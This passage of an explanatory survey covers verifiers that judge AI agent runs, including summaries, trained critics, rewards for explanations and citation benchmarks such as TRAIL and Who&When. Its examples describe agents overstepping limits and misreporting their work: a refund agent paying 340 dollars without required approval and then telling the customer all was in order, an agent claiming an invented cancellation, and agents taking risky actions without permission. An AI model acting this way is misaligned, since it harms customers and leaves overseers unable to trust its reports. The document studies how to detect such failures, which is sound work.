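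The limit is zero for the judge in Mohammadi's experiment that saw only the request and the reply, at least for the faults that left the reply unchanged. The judge at first flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type. When Mohammadi repeated the test two months later with newer software for running the model, it flagged between 20% and 26%. The gap was zero both times. Someone who looked only at the detection rate would have thought that the judge had become much worse, when it had never detected these faults.

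If a summary is made only from the transcript, even an ideal verifier can't rate the run more accurately from the summary than from the full transcript, because summarising can remove differences between runs but can't create real ones. A summary can raise this limit only if the summariser has another source of information. In *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026), for example, the model that summarises a programming agent's run also receives a reference solution. That system uses its summaries to estimate benchmark scores, but a verifier's summariser could also use a reference solution.

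### Why a shorter text may still work better

The limit applies to the best possible verifier, and real ones can fall well short of it. Suppose a perfect reader could achieve a gap of 95 points from the full transcript, but an actual model loses track of the evidence and achieves 50. If a summary lowers the limit to 70 points but the model achieves 65 with it, the shop should use the summary. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* acknowledges that judges pay less attention to what matters in long inputs, but also that aggressive cutting can break the chain of cause and effect needed for a diagnosis.

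The abstractor result supports this argument, but only weakly. The transcripts in the paper's examples contain only a few tool calls, so length was probably not the main difficulty. The abstractor also changed several things at once by removing detail, adding another model call and stating whether the agent had asked for confirmation, which is close to what the verifier had to decide. Without a comparison to a verifier that read the full transcript and was told to look for confirmation, the gain could have come from the shorter text or from the explicit check for confirmation.

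The 98% recognition rate for short descriptions has a similar problem. The model that wrote those descriptions had a list of possible risks, and a description could be as pointed as "the agent deleted the files without verifying their importance". Also, all 328 cases were risky, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%.

Mohammadi's results suggest that instructions matter even when the record is short. His runs normally had six steps. On faults that left the reply unchanged, the 14-billion-parameter judge had a gap of 69 points when it saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, and 100 points when it was told to check each step. But the step-checking judge mostly missed promises that the agent had invented in its reply, with a gap of only 18 points. In one case, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. Although the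 record was short and contained all the evidence, the judge found that each of the six steps followed the procedure and passed the run.

*Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compares condensed records more directly. An agent attempted each of 361 desktop tasks ten times, and a judge picked the attempt that looked best. With GPT-5 Mini as the agent, a single attempt succeeded 49.8% of the time on average. The judge's choice succeeded 55.0% of the time when it read summaries of three to six sentences, 56.0% when it looked at screenshots, 56.8% when it read a caption for each screenshot, and 60.2% when it read step-by-step narratives of what each action changed.

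A short general summary was the worst of the four, and a condensed record that kept every step was the best. This supports condensing by step, but the screenshots do not fairly represent the full transcript. The judge received only five from each run because ten complete runs would not fit in its context window.

*Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* reports a similar advantage for text. Its judge reads a transcript trimmed to 50,000 characters and lists the steps where the run went wrong. On one set of failed runs, the judge listed a step within three steps of 83% of the failures people had marked, compared with 45% for an older method that used the same model in several calls. However, the two methods differ in much more than the length of the text. Every run in the test had failed, so the test did not measure a false alarm rate.

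### Who writes the summary

An agent's own summary takes the least work to produce, but it repeats whatever the agent got wrong. In an example from Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, an agent's click on a Save button does not register, and the agent mistakenly reports that it saved the file. Their system therefore has a separate model write the narrative from the action and the screenshots before and after it, with a close-up of where the agent clicked. The narrative gives the verifier some evidence of what the click did, which the agent's report would not.

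If the verifier writes the summary itself, as Petri's judge does, gaps in the summary need not affect the rating. But the verifier must still read the full transcript, and its limited attention remains a problem. *What and When to Distill* leaves open whether its judge can process enough of the record to summarise it faithfully. The summary is also a poor check on the rating, because anything the verifier overlooked would probably affect both.

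A third model can at least make different mistakes. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested how much it matters which model writes the summary, using GPT-5 and a much smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-30B. The small model also served as the agent and succeeded in 33.3% of single attempts.

| Writer of the narratives | Judge | Success rate of the chosen run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | Qwen3-VL | 40.9% |
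| GPT-5 | Qwen3-VL | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | GPT-5 | 49.4% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 51.5% |

A better summary writer added 2 to 4 points, and a better judge added 7 to 9. If the budget covers only one strong model, these figures suggest using it as the judge. That may not hold when summaries omit whole steps, because no judge can recover a missing step. The experiment also didn't test the agent as the summary writer, so it doesn't show how much it helps to have a writer independent of the agent.

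Even a capable, separate writer makes errors. The same team examined 12 cases in which the judge had actually chosen the wrong run, and traced eight to mistakes in the narrative. In one, the agent had set a photo's vibrancy to −17, but the writer missed the minus sign and reported 17. The other four involved runs where the agent had handed work to a helper that wrote code. When the helper did everything in one step, the narrative was short. The judge tended to choose runs with many described actions, including some in which the agent had overwritten the helper's correct work. The amount of activity a summary describes can therefore affect the rating independently of whether the run succeeded.

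Designers also have to decide how much the summariser may conclude. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* instructs its summariser to describe visible actions and edits without inferring whether they were correct, so the verifier cannot copy a verdict from the summary. But a summariser that may not consider what went wrong needs another way to decide what is relevant. The abstractor's instruction about confirmation is a sensible compromise, because it requires a fact that bears on the verdict and leaves the verdict to the verifier.

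### Carrying turn numbers through the summary

Suppose a summariser condenses the refund run like this:

> The customer asked for a refund. The agent looked up the order, read the refund policy, dealt with the claim and told the customer that everything was in order.

Every statement is true, but the payment at turn 27 is missing. The same text would fit a run in which a manager had approved the refund at turn 20. A verifier with only this summary cannot tell the two apart, and it has no way to cite turn 27. If its instructions require citations anyway, it might guess a number or point to the closing message. A better summary would be:

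> [12] The policy requires a manager's approval for refunds above 200 dollars. [27] The agent refunded 340 dollars. Turns 1 to 26 contain no request for approval and no reply granting it. [40] The agent told the customer that everything was in order.

The sentence about turns 1 to 26 matters as much as the payment, because if the summary simply did not mention an approval, the verifier could not tell whether the manager had never given one or the summariser had left it out.

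The summary has to use the turn numbers of the original transcript. If the summariser renumbered its four statements from 1 to 4, a citation to statement 2 would lead a reader to turn 2, which has nothing to do with the payment. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* avoids this by keeping each step's identifier, type and input even when it shortens the result. However, its rules cut the results of apparently normal steps first, so the summary would keep the call that paid 340 dollars, which is an input, but might lose the text of the policy, which is a result.

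*Atlas* (2026), a tool that helps researchers inspect long agent runs, keeps the same connection for human readers. It condenses a run into a tree in which each node below the root is one turn, and it links files and other outputs to the turns associated with them. Anthropic's usage summaries have coarser citations, which point to a whole interaction. That is enough to confirm that a user is running a click farm, but in the shop example, staff would have to search the customer's forty-turn case for the payment.

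Requiring citations does little to improve the verdict. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues required their judge to cite the narratives, the success rate of the chosen runs rose by about one point. The main benefit is that a person can check the summary. If the summary gives a refund as 240 dollars and cites entry 27, a reader can look up that entry and find that the refund was 340 dollars.

Turn numbers do not help a reader find what the summary omitted. Anthropic's reviewers partly addressed this by reading a random sample of a user's prompts as well as the cited ones. Random sampling would be a slow way to find one payment in forty turns, but the shop knows which tool moves money. A program could list every call to that tool and check that each appears in the summary.

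## Training a verifier to rate and explain

Petri's judge and the abstractor's verifier rely on prompts alone, but developers can also train a verifier on labeled work. Some training methods need only the work and a label such as "correct" or "incorrect", while others also need a written explanation for the model to imitate.

Most of this research uses maths problems, because a program can compare the final answer with the known one. Their solutions are far shorter than an agent's run and come with no tool log, so the results may not carry over to agents. OpenHands, a company that makes coding agents, has come closer to real use by training a verifier on sessions with its users.

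### Imitating written checks

Early trained verifiers were mostly classifiers. They read a problem and a proposed solution and output a number between 0 and 1, without writing anything. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Verifiers*, first released in 2024, trained language models to give the verdict in words instead. In the simpler version, the model answers the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and its score is the probability it assigns to "Yes". In the fuller version, the model first writes a step-by-step check c. It does this K times, and the score is the average:

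r = (1/K) Σ p(Yes | problem, solution, cₖ)

The researchers averaged K = 32 checks. The checks differ because the model samples its words at random, and averaging reduces the effect of any one bad check.

Training uses next-token prediction, the ordinary method for language models. Let w₁, w₂, … be the tokens of a good check followed by the right verdict. Training reduces the loss

L = −Σ log p(wₜ | problem, solution, w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

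which is small when the model gives a high probability to each token of the example. The researchers also mixed in correct solutions for the model to imitate. This made it a better verifier, although too many solutions made it worse.

Another model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, wrote the checks for the grade-school maths problems, and its unaided checks were often poor. Keeping only the checks that reached the right verdict still left bad ones, because a guess between Yes and No is right half the time. The team therefore gave Gemini a reference solution while it wrote the checks, and then applied the filter. A verifier trained on these checks picked solutions that were right 91.7% of the time, compared with 87.8% for one trained on unaided checks. The verifier never received a reference solution.

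Using the strongest verifier to pick the best of 16 solutions raised the share of grade-school problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. In one problem, two streaming services "normally cost $10 a month each" but come with a 20% discount as a bundle. The proposed solution takes $10 as the price of both and prices the bundle at $8 instead of $16. The classifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. The generative verifier worked out the price of the bundle in its written check, found the mistake and gave the solution 0.0015.

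The simpler version, which wrote no check, did about as well as the classifier or slightly better, so most of the improvement came from writing the check. But the version that wrote checks used far more computation, because it made 32 attempts at each solution. The trained verifiers also did better than Gemini 1.0 Pro prompted as a judge, even though they were smaller and Gemini had written the checks they learned from.

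### Rewarding the rating

Reinforcement learning does not need the good example checks that imitation requires. The model writes its own judgments, a formula assigns each one a reward, and training makes judgments with higher rewards more likely. *Calibrated Reasoning*, a September 2025 paper by Garg, Tekin and colleagues at the AI chip company Cerebras, describes using this method to train an "Explanatory Verifier".

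Their verifier reads a problem with two proposed solutions, reasons in writing and then rates each solution from 0 to 10. The label y is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. The formula first converts a rating v to a number between 0.1 and 0.9, and then computes the reward:

p = 0.1 + 0.08v

R = y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

The total reward is the sum for the two solutions. A rating of 10 earns −0.11 if the solution is correct and −2.30 if it is incorrect, while a rating of 5 earns −0.69 either way. The reward therefore penalizes confident mistakes much more than cautious ratings. If a solution of a certain kind is correct 70% of the time, the expected reward is highest at a rating of 7.5, which makes p equal to 0.7. This reward encourages the verifier to express doubt in its ratings, and if the verifier is well calibrated, users can treat a 7.5 as about a 70% chance of success.

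The training method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each input, the model writes a group of judgments, 16 in the first stage of this experiment. GRPO compares the reward Rᵢ of each judgment with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes judgments with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. A further term keeps the model from moving too far from where it started. The team discarded groups in which every judgment earned the same reward, because the model can't learn from them.

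Suppose a verifier for the shop judges the failed refund run four times and gives ratings of 2, 3, 3 and 8. The rewards are −0.30, −0.42, −0.42 and −1.35, so the values of A are 0.75, 0.48, 0.48 and −1.72. Training strongly discourages the judgment with the rating of 8. But A applies to the whole judgment, including the reasoning. If the judgment with the rating of 2 included a false claim that the agent had paid the wrong customer, training would make that claim more likely too.

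The first stage used a small dataset of 3,634 pairs of solutions to 628 maths problems, with 294 pairs held back for testing. Garg and colleagues kept only problems that could be checked automatically and reliably, which excluded proofs, ambiguous questions and anything without a single numeric answer. Before training, the model gave almost every solution a high rating. Training improved its performance on every combination of right and wrong solutions, including pairs where both were wrong. Majority voting fails on those pairs if the wrong answers agree.

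In the second stage, the team added programming problems and the ratings bunched around 5. They suspected that the problems were too hard for the amount of text the model could write, so they raised the limit and removed the hardest problems. The reward formula helps to explain the bunching, because if half the solutions are correct and the verifier cannot tell which, it does best by rating them all 5.

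On problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, the team used the verifier to decide when to stop generating answers. When a larger model wrote the answers, this method reached 77% accuracy using about three quarters of the tokens that majority voting needed.

### A verifier that uses tools

A verifier that only reads and writes text can make arithmetic mistakes. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier that works over several turns and can run Python code. It checks each solution forward from the problem, testing whether each step follows from the one before, and backward from the final answer, testing whether the answer meets every condition in the problem. In the refund case, a backward check would start from the payment of 340 dollars and look for what had to happen first, which would lead it to the missing approval. But the researchers tested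 the method mainly on mathematics.

They trained the verifier first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. They sampled eight solutions to each problem and kept only the problems that had both correct and incorrect solutions. A language model then wrote full transcripts of forward and backward checks, and the team kept those that ended in the correct verdict. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to imitate 15,000 of these transcripts. They excluded the results of the Python code from the loss because the verifier needs to learn to use those results, not predict them. For reinforcement learning, they applied GRPO to another 50,000 samples, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

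The table shows the share of problems solved when each scorer picked the best of 128 solutions. The first two scorers are trained models that output only numbers, either for the whole solution or for each step.

| Scorer | MATH500 | GSM8K | Gaokao2023 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B (whole solution) | 53.8% | 87.6% | 39.7% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (each step) | 70.2% | 95.4% | 54.3% | 46.7% |
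| Qwen3-4B, prompted to reason | 72.4% | 92.2% | 51.9% | 36.7% |
| AgentV-RL, built on Qwen3-4B | 79.0% | 93.3% | 57.4% | 53.3% |

The paper's headline gain of 25.2 points is the difference between AgentV-RL and Skywork on MATH500. The fairer comparison is with the model the team started from, which AgentV-RL beat by 6.6 points. On GSM8K, the easiest of the four sets, the step-by-step scorer did better than AgentV-RL.

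It is also hard to tell how much of the gain came from training. One chart shows accuracy rising from the untrained two-way check to the imitation stage, and again after reinforcement learning. But a separate comparison of model sizes, which the paper describes as using no training, lists the same figures for the 4-billion-parameter model as for the trained verifier, probably because of a labelling mistake. The two-way check also needed more computation, averaging 8,349 tokens per solution compared with 2,560 for the base model, and took nearly three times as long.

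### Learning from real coding sessions

Programmers who use a coding agent rarely mark its work as right or wrong. They ask for changes, fix things themselves and accept some of the code. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenHands trained a verifier, called a critic, on 38,241 such conversations. OpenHands includes the critic in its software, so it was evaluating its own product, but it has released the model for others to test.

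The team first cut each conversation into segments. A segment begins with a user's request and ends when the agent signals that it has finished. If the user then asks for a correction, a new segment begins. This produced 151,837 segments. The team next had to find out which had gone well.

Two signals from later events served as labels. The first is whether the project accepted the pull request, a bundle of proposed code changes, that the segment contributed to. This is a crude label, because every segment behind an accepted pull request counts as a success, even if a person later rewrote its code. The second is code survival:

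survival = lines from the segment that remain in the final accepted change / all lines the segment added or modified

If an agent writes 100 lines and 60 remain, survival is 0.6. Only 6% of segments had a label from a pull request, and 4% had a survival label.

To learn from the rest, the team used rubrics, a list of 24 features to look for in the transcript. Thirteen cover the agent's behaviour, such as misunderstanding the request, skipping tests or taking risky actions without permission. Most of the others cover the user's next message, such as a complaint or a request to undo the work. OpenAI's o3 marked which features appeared in each segment, without access to the outcomes. The critic, a 4-billion-parameter model, then learned to predict the features and, where a label existed, the outcome. It outputs a score and a set of flags. o3's instructions also required a short reason with evidence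 for each flag, but the critic does not learn to write these reasons.

Wang, Chen and colleagues measured the critic by its area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the critic gives a randomly chosen successful segment a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one, with a tie counting as half. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect critic has an AUC of 1. If the shop's verifier gave only a pass or a fail, its detection rate of 80% and false alarm rate of 10% would give an AUC of 0.85.

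The announcement of OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) gives an AUC of 0.45 to 0.48 for a critic trained only on benchmark data, 0.58 for one trained on pull requests and 0.69 for one trained on code survival. The last two used rubrics, but the paper also tested critics without rubrics. Each critic picked the best of eight attempts at programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark with automatic tests. The final column covers the 148 of 500 tasks where some attempts passed and others failed.

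| Training data | AUC on real sessions | Chosen attempt passed |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark only | 0.48 (pull requests), 0.45 (survival) | 45.6% |
| Pull requests | 0.64 | 57.1% |
| Pull requests and rubrics | 0.58 | 72.1% |
| Survival | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| Survival and rubrics (best version) | 0.69 | 73.8% |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 57.9% |

The first row matters most to anyone who plans to train a verifier on test tasks and use it on real ones, because that critic was no better than chance at predicting what happened to real code. The scores of 0.58 and 0.69 can't be compared directly, because the team tested each critic against the kind of label it had learned from. Code survival may be the better training label, or it may just be easier to predict.

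The rubrics had a mixed effect. They lowered the AUC for pull requests from 0.64 to 0.58. For survival, they raised the AUC from 0.65 to 0.69 in the version that counted a segment as successful only if all its code survived, but lowered it to 0.54 and 0.51 in two other versions. On the benchmark tasks, the rubrics helped the critic choose among attempts in three of the four versions, perhaps partly because they made the critic less dependent on which model had done the work. Without rubrics, the critic trained on survival did better than chance with attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 but worse than chance with attempts by Claude Opus 4.5. With rubrics, the best version did slightly better than chance with both.

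The gain of 15.9 points over a random choice, measured on tasks with mixed results, also falls to 4.6 points over all 500 tasks, from 73.2% to 77.8%. The critic was choosing among eight attempts, four from each Claude model. When it chose among four attempts by a single model, again on tasks with mixed results, it gained only 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus. Part of the larger gain may come from recognising the stronger model's work.

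The critic is also limited to 64,000 tokens and drops the start of anything longer. More than a tenth of the segments exceeded that limit. In a long refund case, the policy at turn 12 would be among the first things dropped.

### What writing an explanation adds

The OpenHands critic writes no reasons, and neither does the judge in the forum post *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*. That judge rates critiques of arguments in subjects such as philosophy and decision theory, where reasons might seem indispensable. The researchers had ratings from human experts but few comments explaining them, and writing example reasoning for every critique would have taken the experts far more work.

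They therefore trained Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, to output a single digit from 0 to 9 without writing anything first. This takes one forward pass, which is a single computation of the probabilities for the next token. The rating is the average of the ten digits, weighted by those probabilities. Training pushes the probabilities towards a bell curve centred on the expert's rating, so it penalises near misses only slightly.

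Before training, the team measured how much written reasoning helped. Their error measure is based on how often a judge ranks two critiques in the wrong order. For Qwen, the error was 0.108 with an immediate rating and 0.100 with written reasoning, averaged over three attempts. For Claude Opus 4.8, the error fell from 0.065 to 0.050 with written reasoning. The reduction was about 8% for Qwen, the weaker model, and 23% for Claude.

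Training Qwen to rate immediately helped it more than writing had. On each of five splits of the data, the trained judge had a lower error on new critiques than the untrained one, and it closed about half the gap to Opus. On one split, longer training on only 262 critiques cut the error from 0.111 to 0.053. Much of the improvement was on bad critiques written by models. The untrained judge had scored 29% of these at 0.9 or higher, and the trained judge scored none that high. The gains persisted when the team reworded the critiques, so the judge had learned more than the wording of its examples, but it could still have been relying on surface features that survive rewording.

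Together with the maths results, this suggests that writing helps most when the judgment depends on intermediate steps. The price of the streaming bundle is hard to get right without working it out, whereas a model may often recognise at once whether a critique of a philosophical argument is good. The refund case seems closer to the streaming bundle, since the verifier must compare an amount with a limit and search 26 turns for an approval. This is only a guess, because these experiments didn't test an immediate rating on a case like that.

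Reasons written after the rating cannot improve it and can only help a reader, which may be another model. Garg and colleagues had a model answer each maths problem again, using the Explanatory Verifier's reasoning as a guide. Compared with a simple consistency check, this raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 65% to 71%, but changed accuracy by no more than two points for two other models. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so six points is about two problems.

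AgentV-RL's critiques had a larger effect. On AIME 2024, 40.0% of answers were correct after one round of revision using its critiques, compared with 16.7% using critiques from the untrained base model. Neither experiment tested revision with the ratings alone, so some of the benefit may come just from knowing that the first answer was wrong.

### Where the labels come from

Each of these verifiers learns to predict its labels, which are not always the same as good work.

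| Verifier | What decides the label | Written reasons in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Generative verifiers | Whether the final answer is correct | Model-written, kept if the verdict was right |
| Explanatory Verifier | An automatic check of the answer | None |
| AgentV-RL | Whether the final answer is correct | Model-written, kept if the verdict was right |
| OpenHands' critic | Whether a project accepted the change or kept the code | None, but o3 marked 24 features |
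| Conceptual-reasoning judge | A human expert's rating | None |

The shop has no known correct answer to check a refund against. It could instead collect outcomes, as OpenHands did, and count a case as successful if, for example, the customer did not complain within a month. The 340-dollar refund would then count as a success. A verifier trained on those labels would learn to pass such payments, and its AUC on new cases could still be very high.

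The OpenHands data contain a similar problem. On the benchmarks, segments that o3 flagged for incomplete work were 21 percentage points less likely to succeed than others. In real sessions, segments with the same flag succeeded about as often as others. Segments flagged for risky actions without permission were five points more likely to succeed, and those where the agent kept repeating a failed action were six points more likely. These are correlations, and o3's flags may be wrong, since the team never had people verify them. But code can stay in a project regardless of how the agent produced it, so training a verifier only on which code survived gives it no signal to penalize shortcuts that worked.

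Expert labels avoid this problem but take time. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) began with proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. As the proofs grew harder, the team used the verifier itself to label them. It analysed each new proof many times, and further checks tested whether the faults it reported were real. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score held up, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a real fault, the proof received a 1. The team sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and the team reports that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments. But if every analysis misses a fault, the proof enters the training data as correct, and the verifier learns to keep missing that kind of fault.

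### The right rating for the wrong reason

Shao and colleagues also point out that when the reward depends only on the score, a verifier that correctly gives a proof a 0 earns the full reward even if the fault it describes does not exist. For the refund run, "2 out of 10, because the agent paid the wrong customer" would earn as much as "2 out of 10, because no manager approved the payment". The filter used for the generative verifiers and AgentV-RL has the same problem, since it keeps any check that ends in the right verdict.

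Rewarding ratings alone might still improve the reasons indirectly, because a model that finds the real fault should give the right rating more often, but the evidence for this is not encouraging. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to choose the better of two chatbot answers and explain the choice, then counted how many of the correct choices came with reasons that missed the decisive point. In one illustration, a user describes freezing during a presentation, and the model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because it has bullet points.

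The table shows the results for a 14-billion-parameter judge on one of their three test sets.

| Training | Correct choices | Correct choices with wrong reasons | Right choice and right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| Reward for the choice | 75.5% | 46.9% | 40.1% |
| Reward for choice and reason together | 76.3% | 29.2% | 54.0% |

Rewarding only the choice made the judge slightly more accurate but its reasons worse. The effect on reasons was mixed for a smaller judge with 8 billion parameters, which gave wrong reasons slightly less often on this test set and slightly more often on the other two. Gemini 3 Pro wrote or compiled the reference reasons and also checked whether each judge's reasons matched them, so the measure of wrong reasons partly reflects agreement with Gemini.

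*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started from reasons written by human experts and found the same pattern, in which training on the choice alone reduced agreement with those reasons. In one example, a user wants advertisements of no more than 100 characters. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the better answer, but gave it credit for a heading that read "Under 100 Characters" and did not count the characters. A judge that accepts a label like that might also accept the refund agent's closing message that everything was in order.

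The remedy in all three projects is to multiply the two rewards:

R = R(rating) × R(explanation)

A verifier can be trained so that a correct rating gets no reward if its explanation is worthless. Wang, Liu and colleagues report that this raised agreement with the experts' reasons from 25% to 37%. It also raised accuracy on two standard tests of judges by 3 and 7 points compared with training on the choice alone. DeepSeek used a separate model, trained on experts' assessments, to score the explanations and supply the reward. The average score rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the ratings stayed the same. Because the same model also measured the improvement, the verifier may partly have learned to write whatever that model scores highly. Any real improvement helped only the people and models that read the explanations.

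Multiplying can penalize a true explanation if the reference reasons are incomplete. The refund run's second fault is that its closing message does not mention the missing approval. A verifier that named only this fault would get no reward if the reference listed only the payment. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a set of tests for mathematical proofs, uses a more lenient scale to train its verifier. It compares the verifier's list of errors with an expert's and gives 1 for an exact match, 0.75 for a basic match, 0.5 for a poor match and 0 for the wrong verdict. Extra errors reported after the first fatal one do not count against the verifier. The drawback is that a correct verdict with poor reasons still gets half the reward.

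All of these methods need a reference explanation or a trusted model to judge the reasons, and the outcome labels that OpenHands collected provide neither. The shop's staff would have to record why each run in the training data failed. For the refund, they could record only the turns that prove the fault, 12 and 27, and a program could compare those with the verifier's citations.

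## Training a verifier to cite the right turns

A program can compare a verifier's citations with a list of correct turns, or people can judge whether the cited evidence convinces them. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), Menick, Trebacz and colleagues at DeepMind used human judgments of this kind to train GopherCite, a language model with 280 billion parameters that answers a question and supports the answer with a quotation from a web page. GopherCite does not judge agents, so it is a precedent only for the citation part of the design.

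### Learning from people's judgments of quotations

GopherCite sends the question to Google Search and reads text from the pages it finds. It then writes a claim, a page title and a quotation, separated by fixed symbols. While it writes the quotation, software allows only words that continue an exact passage on the page, so the model can't misquote.

To get training examples, the team prompted the base model to write tens of thousands of answers in this format, and contractors selected about 5,000 good ones for it to imitate. Contractors also compared pairs of answers and marked whether each answer was plausible (a reasonable reply to the question) and supported (the evidence was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true). The team used 33,242 of these rated pairs to train a reward model to predict which answers people would prefer. They then used its scores to choose the best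 of many answers and to provide the reward for reinforcement learning.

On 115 factual questions with short answers, people judged 80% of answers from the best version of GopherCite both plausible and supported, compared with 83.5% of reference answers written by people. Most of the improvement came from choosing among answers. The imitation-trained model's first answer met the standard 50.4% of the time, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60.9%. The 80% result came from having the imitation-trained model write 64 answers and the reward model choose one. On 121 questions that needed longer explanations, the best version reached 67%.

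GopherCite could also decline to answer, replying "I don't know" when the reward model's score fell below a threshold. When the team set the threshold so that the system attempted 70% of questions, the share of good answers rose above 90% on short questions and above 80% on longer ones. A shop could use the same method to send staff the cases where its verifier has the weakest evidence.

Menick and colleagues warn that a supported claim can still be false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, people rated 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. A verifier would make the same mistake if it passed the refund run based on an exact quotation from the agent's closing message.

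GopherCite has two other limitations that matter for agents. It supports each answer with a single quotation, but showing the refund violation takes two turns. A short quotation also often can't prove that something, such as the manager's approval, is absent. The paper's example is the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher.

The reward model also received only the quotation, not the rest of the source, to match what a user would see. This setup can reward selective evidence. If a manager had approved the refund at turn 20, a judge given only turns 12 and 27 would still rate the case against the agent as convincing.

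### TRAIL: finding every error in a run

In the tests closest to citing turns, a model has to find where a run went wrong. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) contains 148 transcripts of agents doing online research or fixing software. Four people with software engineering experience marked 841 errors and recorded the location, category, evidence, description and severity of each. They also rated each run from 1 to 5 on qualities such as reliability and security. The model under test reads the full transcript and has to produce the same kinds of output, including reasons for its ratings, so TRAIL covers the ratings, explanations and citations in the full design, but not the summary.

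The original results were poor. The strictest measure, joint accuracy, requires both the correct location and the correct category. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 18.3% on the research runs and 5.0% on the programming runs. Several models could not process all the transcripts because some were longer than the models' context windows.

The model whose ratings agreed best with people's was not the best at finding errors. On the research runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's overall ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with the human ratings, compared with 0.46 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Claude's joint accuracy was only 4.7%. A developer who checked only the ratings would have chosen Claude and got much worse citations than Gemini's.

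Precision and recall, which Anthropic calculated for its misuse flags, can also score citations. Suppose the shop's staff list turns 12 and 27 as the correct evidence for the refund case, and the verifier cites turns 12 and 40:

precision = 1 correct citation / 2 citations = ½

recall = 1 correct turn cited / 2 correct turns = ½

Two papers from 2026 use TRAIL's term "location accuracy" for different measures. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) uses it for precision, while *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* uses it for recall. If a run has errors in six different places and a verifier reports only one of them, it scores 100% by the first definition and 17% by the second. Scores from the two papers therefore can't go into the same ranking.

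Madvil and colleagues at Deepchecks, a company that sells evaluation software, report much higher scores than the original paper. Their system uses GPT-5.4 to evaluate each model call and tool call separately, then evaluates the run as a whole.

| Method | Location accuracy, research / programming | Joint accuracy, research / programming |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one call (2025) | 54.6% / 23.8% | 18.3% / 5.0% |
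| GPT-5.4, one call (2026) | 29.2% / 7.0% | 14.6% / 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4 in Deepchecks' system (2026) | 82.3% / 86.0% | 61.6% / 63.8% |

The last two rows differ greatly, even though the single-call version of GPT-5.4 had the advantage of skipping transcripts that were too long for it. But Deepchecks was testing its own product, and its system also used a language model to translate its findings into TRAIL's categories, a step the single-call judges lacked. The figures are best read as evidence that dividing a long transcript helps a verifier avoid pointing to the wrong place. They do not measure what share of the errors the system found.

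Splitting the transcript may also help less with a case like the refund, where the evidence is in two turns far apart. In one of Deepchecks' examples, the separate evaluations missed a poor search for information and a series of wasteful repeated calls. The evaluation of the whole run caught both, but Madvil and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of evaluation locates problems less precisely.

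Low scores should also be compared with guessing. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a GPT-4o judge on 143 TRAIL transcripts, each with one target step. The judge received each step's name, status and attributes. It never named the exact step, although it came within two steps in 18% of cases. Always guessing the middle step would have been right for 10% of the research transcripts and 3% of the programming transcripts.

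### Who&When: finding the decisive error

A run can contain many errors that do not affect its outcome. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, therefore introduced Who&When, a test in which the model must find the error that caused the failure. An error at turn t is decisive if replacing it with a correct action, and letting the later turns follow from the correction, would turn the failure into a success. If several errors meet this condition, the target is the earliest:

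t* = the smallest t for which correcting turn t makes the run succeed

The dataset has 184 annotated failures by teams of agents. Some come from teams that an algorithm assembled, and these runs have at most 10 steps. The rest come from one team that people designed, with runs of up to 130 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labeling the failures. They were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their own annotations and settled these through discussion, so the target turn is partly a matter of judgment.

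Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of having GPT-4o find the error in a transcript: reading it all at once, reading one step at a time until it reported a mistake, and repeatedly choosing which half contained the error. The best methods identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the exact step in only 14.2%. Reading everything at once was better for identifying the agent, and reading step by step was generally better for identifying the step. On the longest transcripts, accuracy on the exact step fell to almost zero with all three methods.

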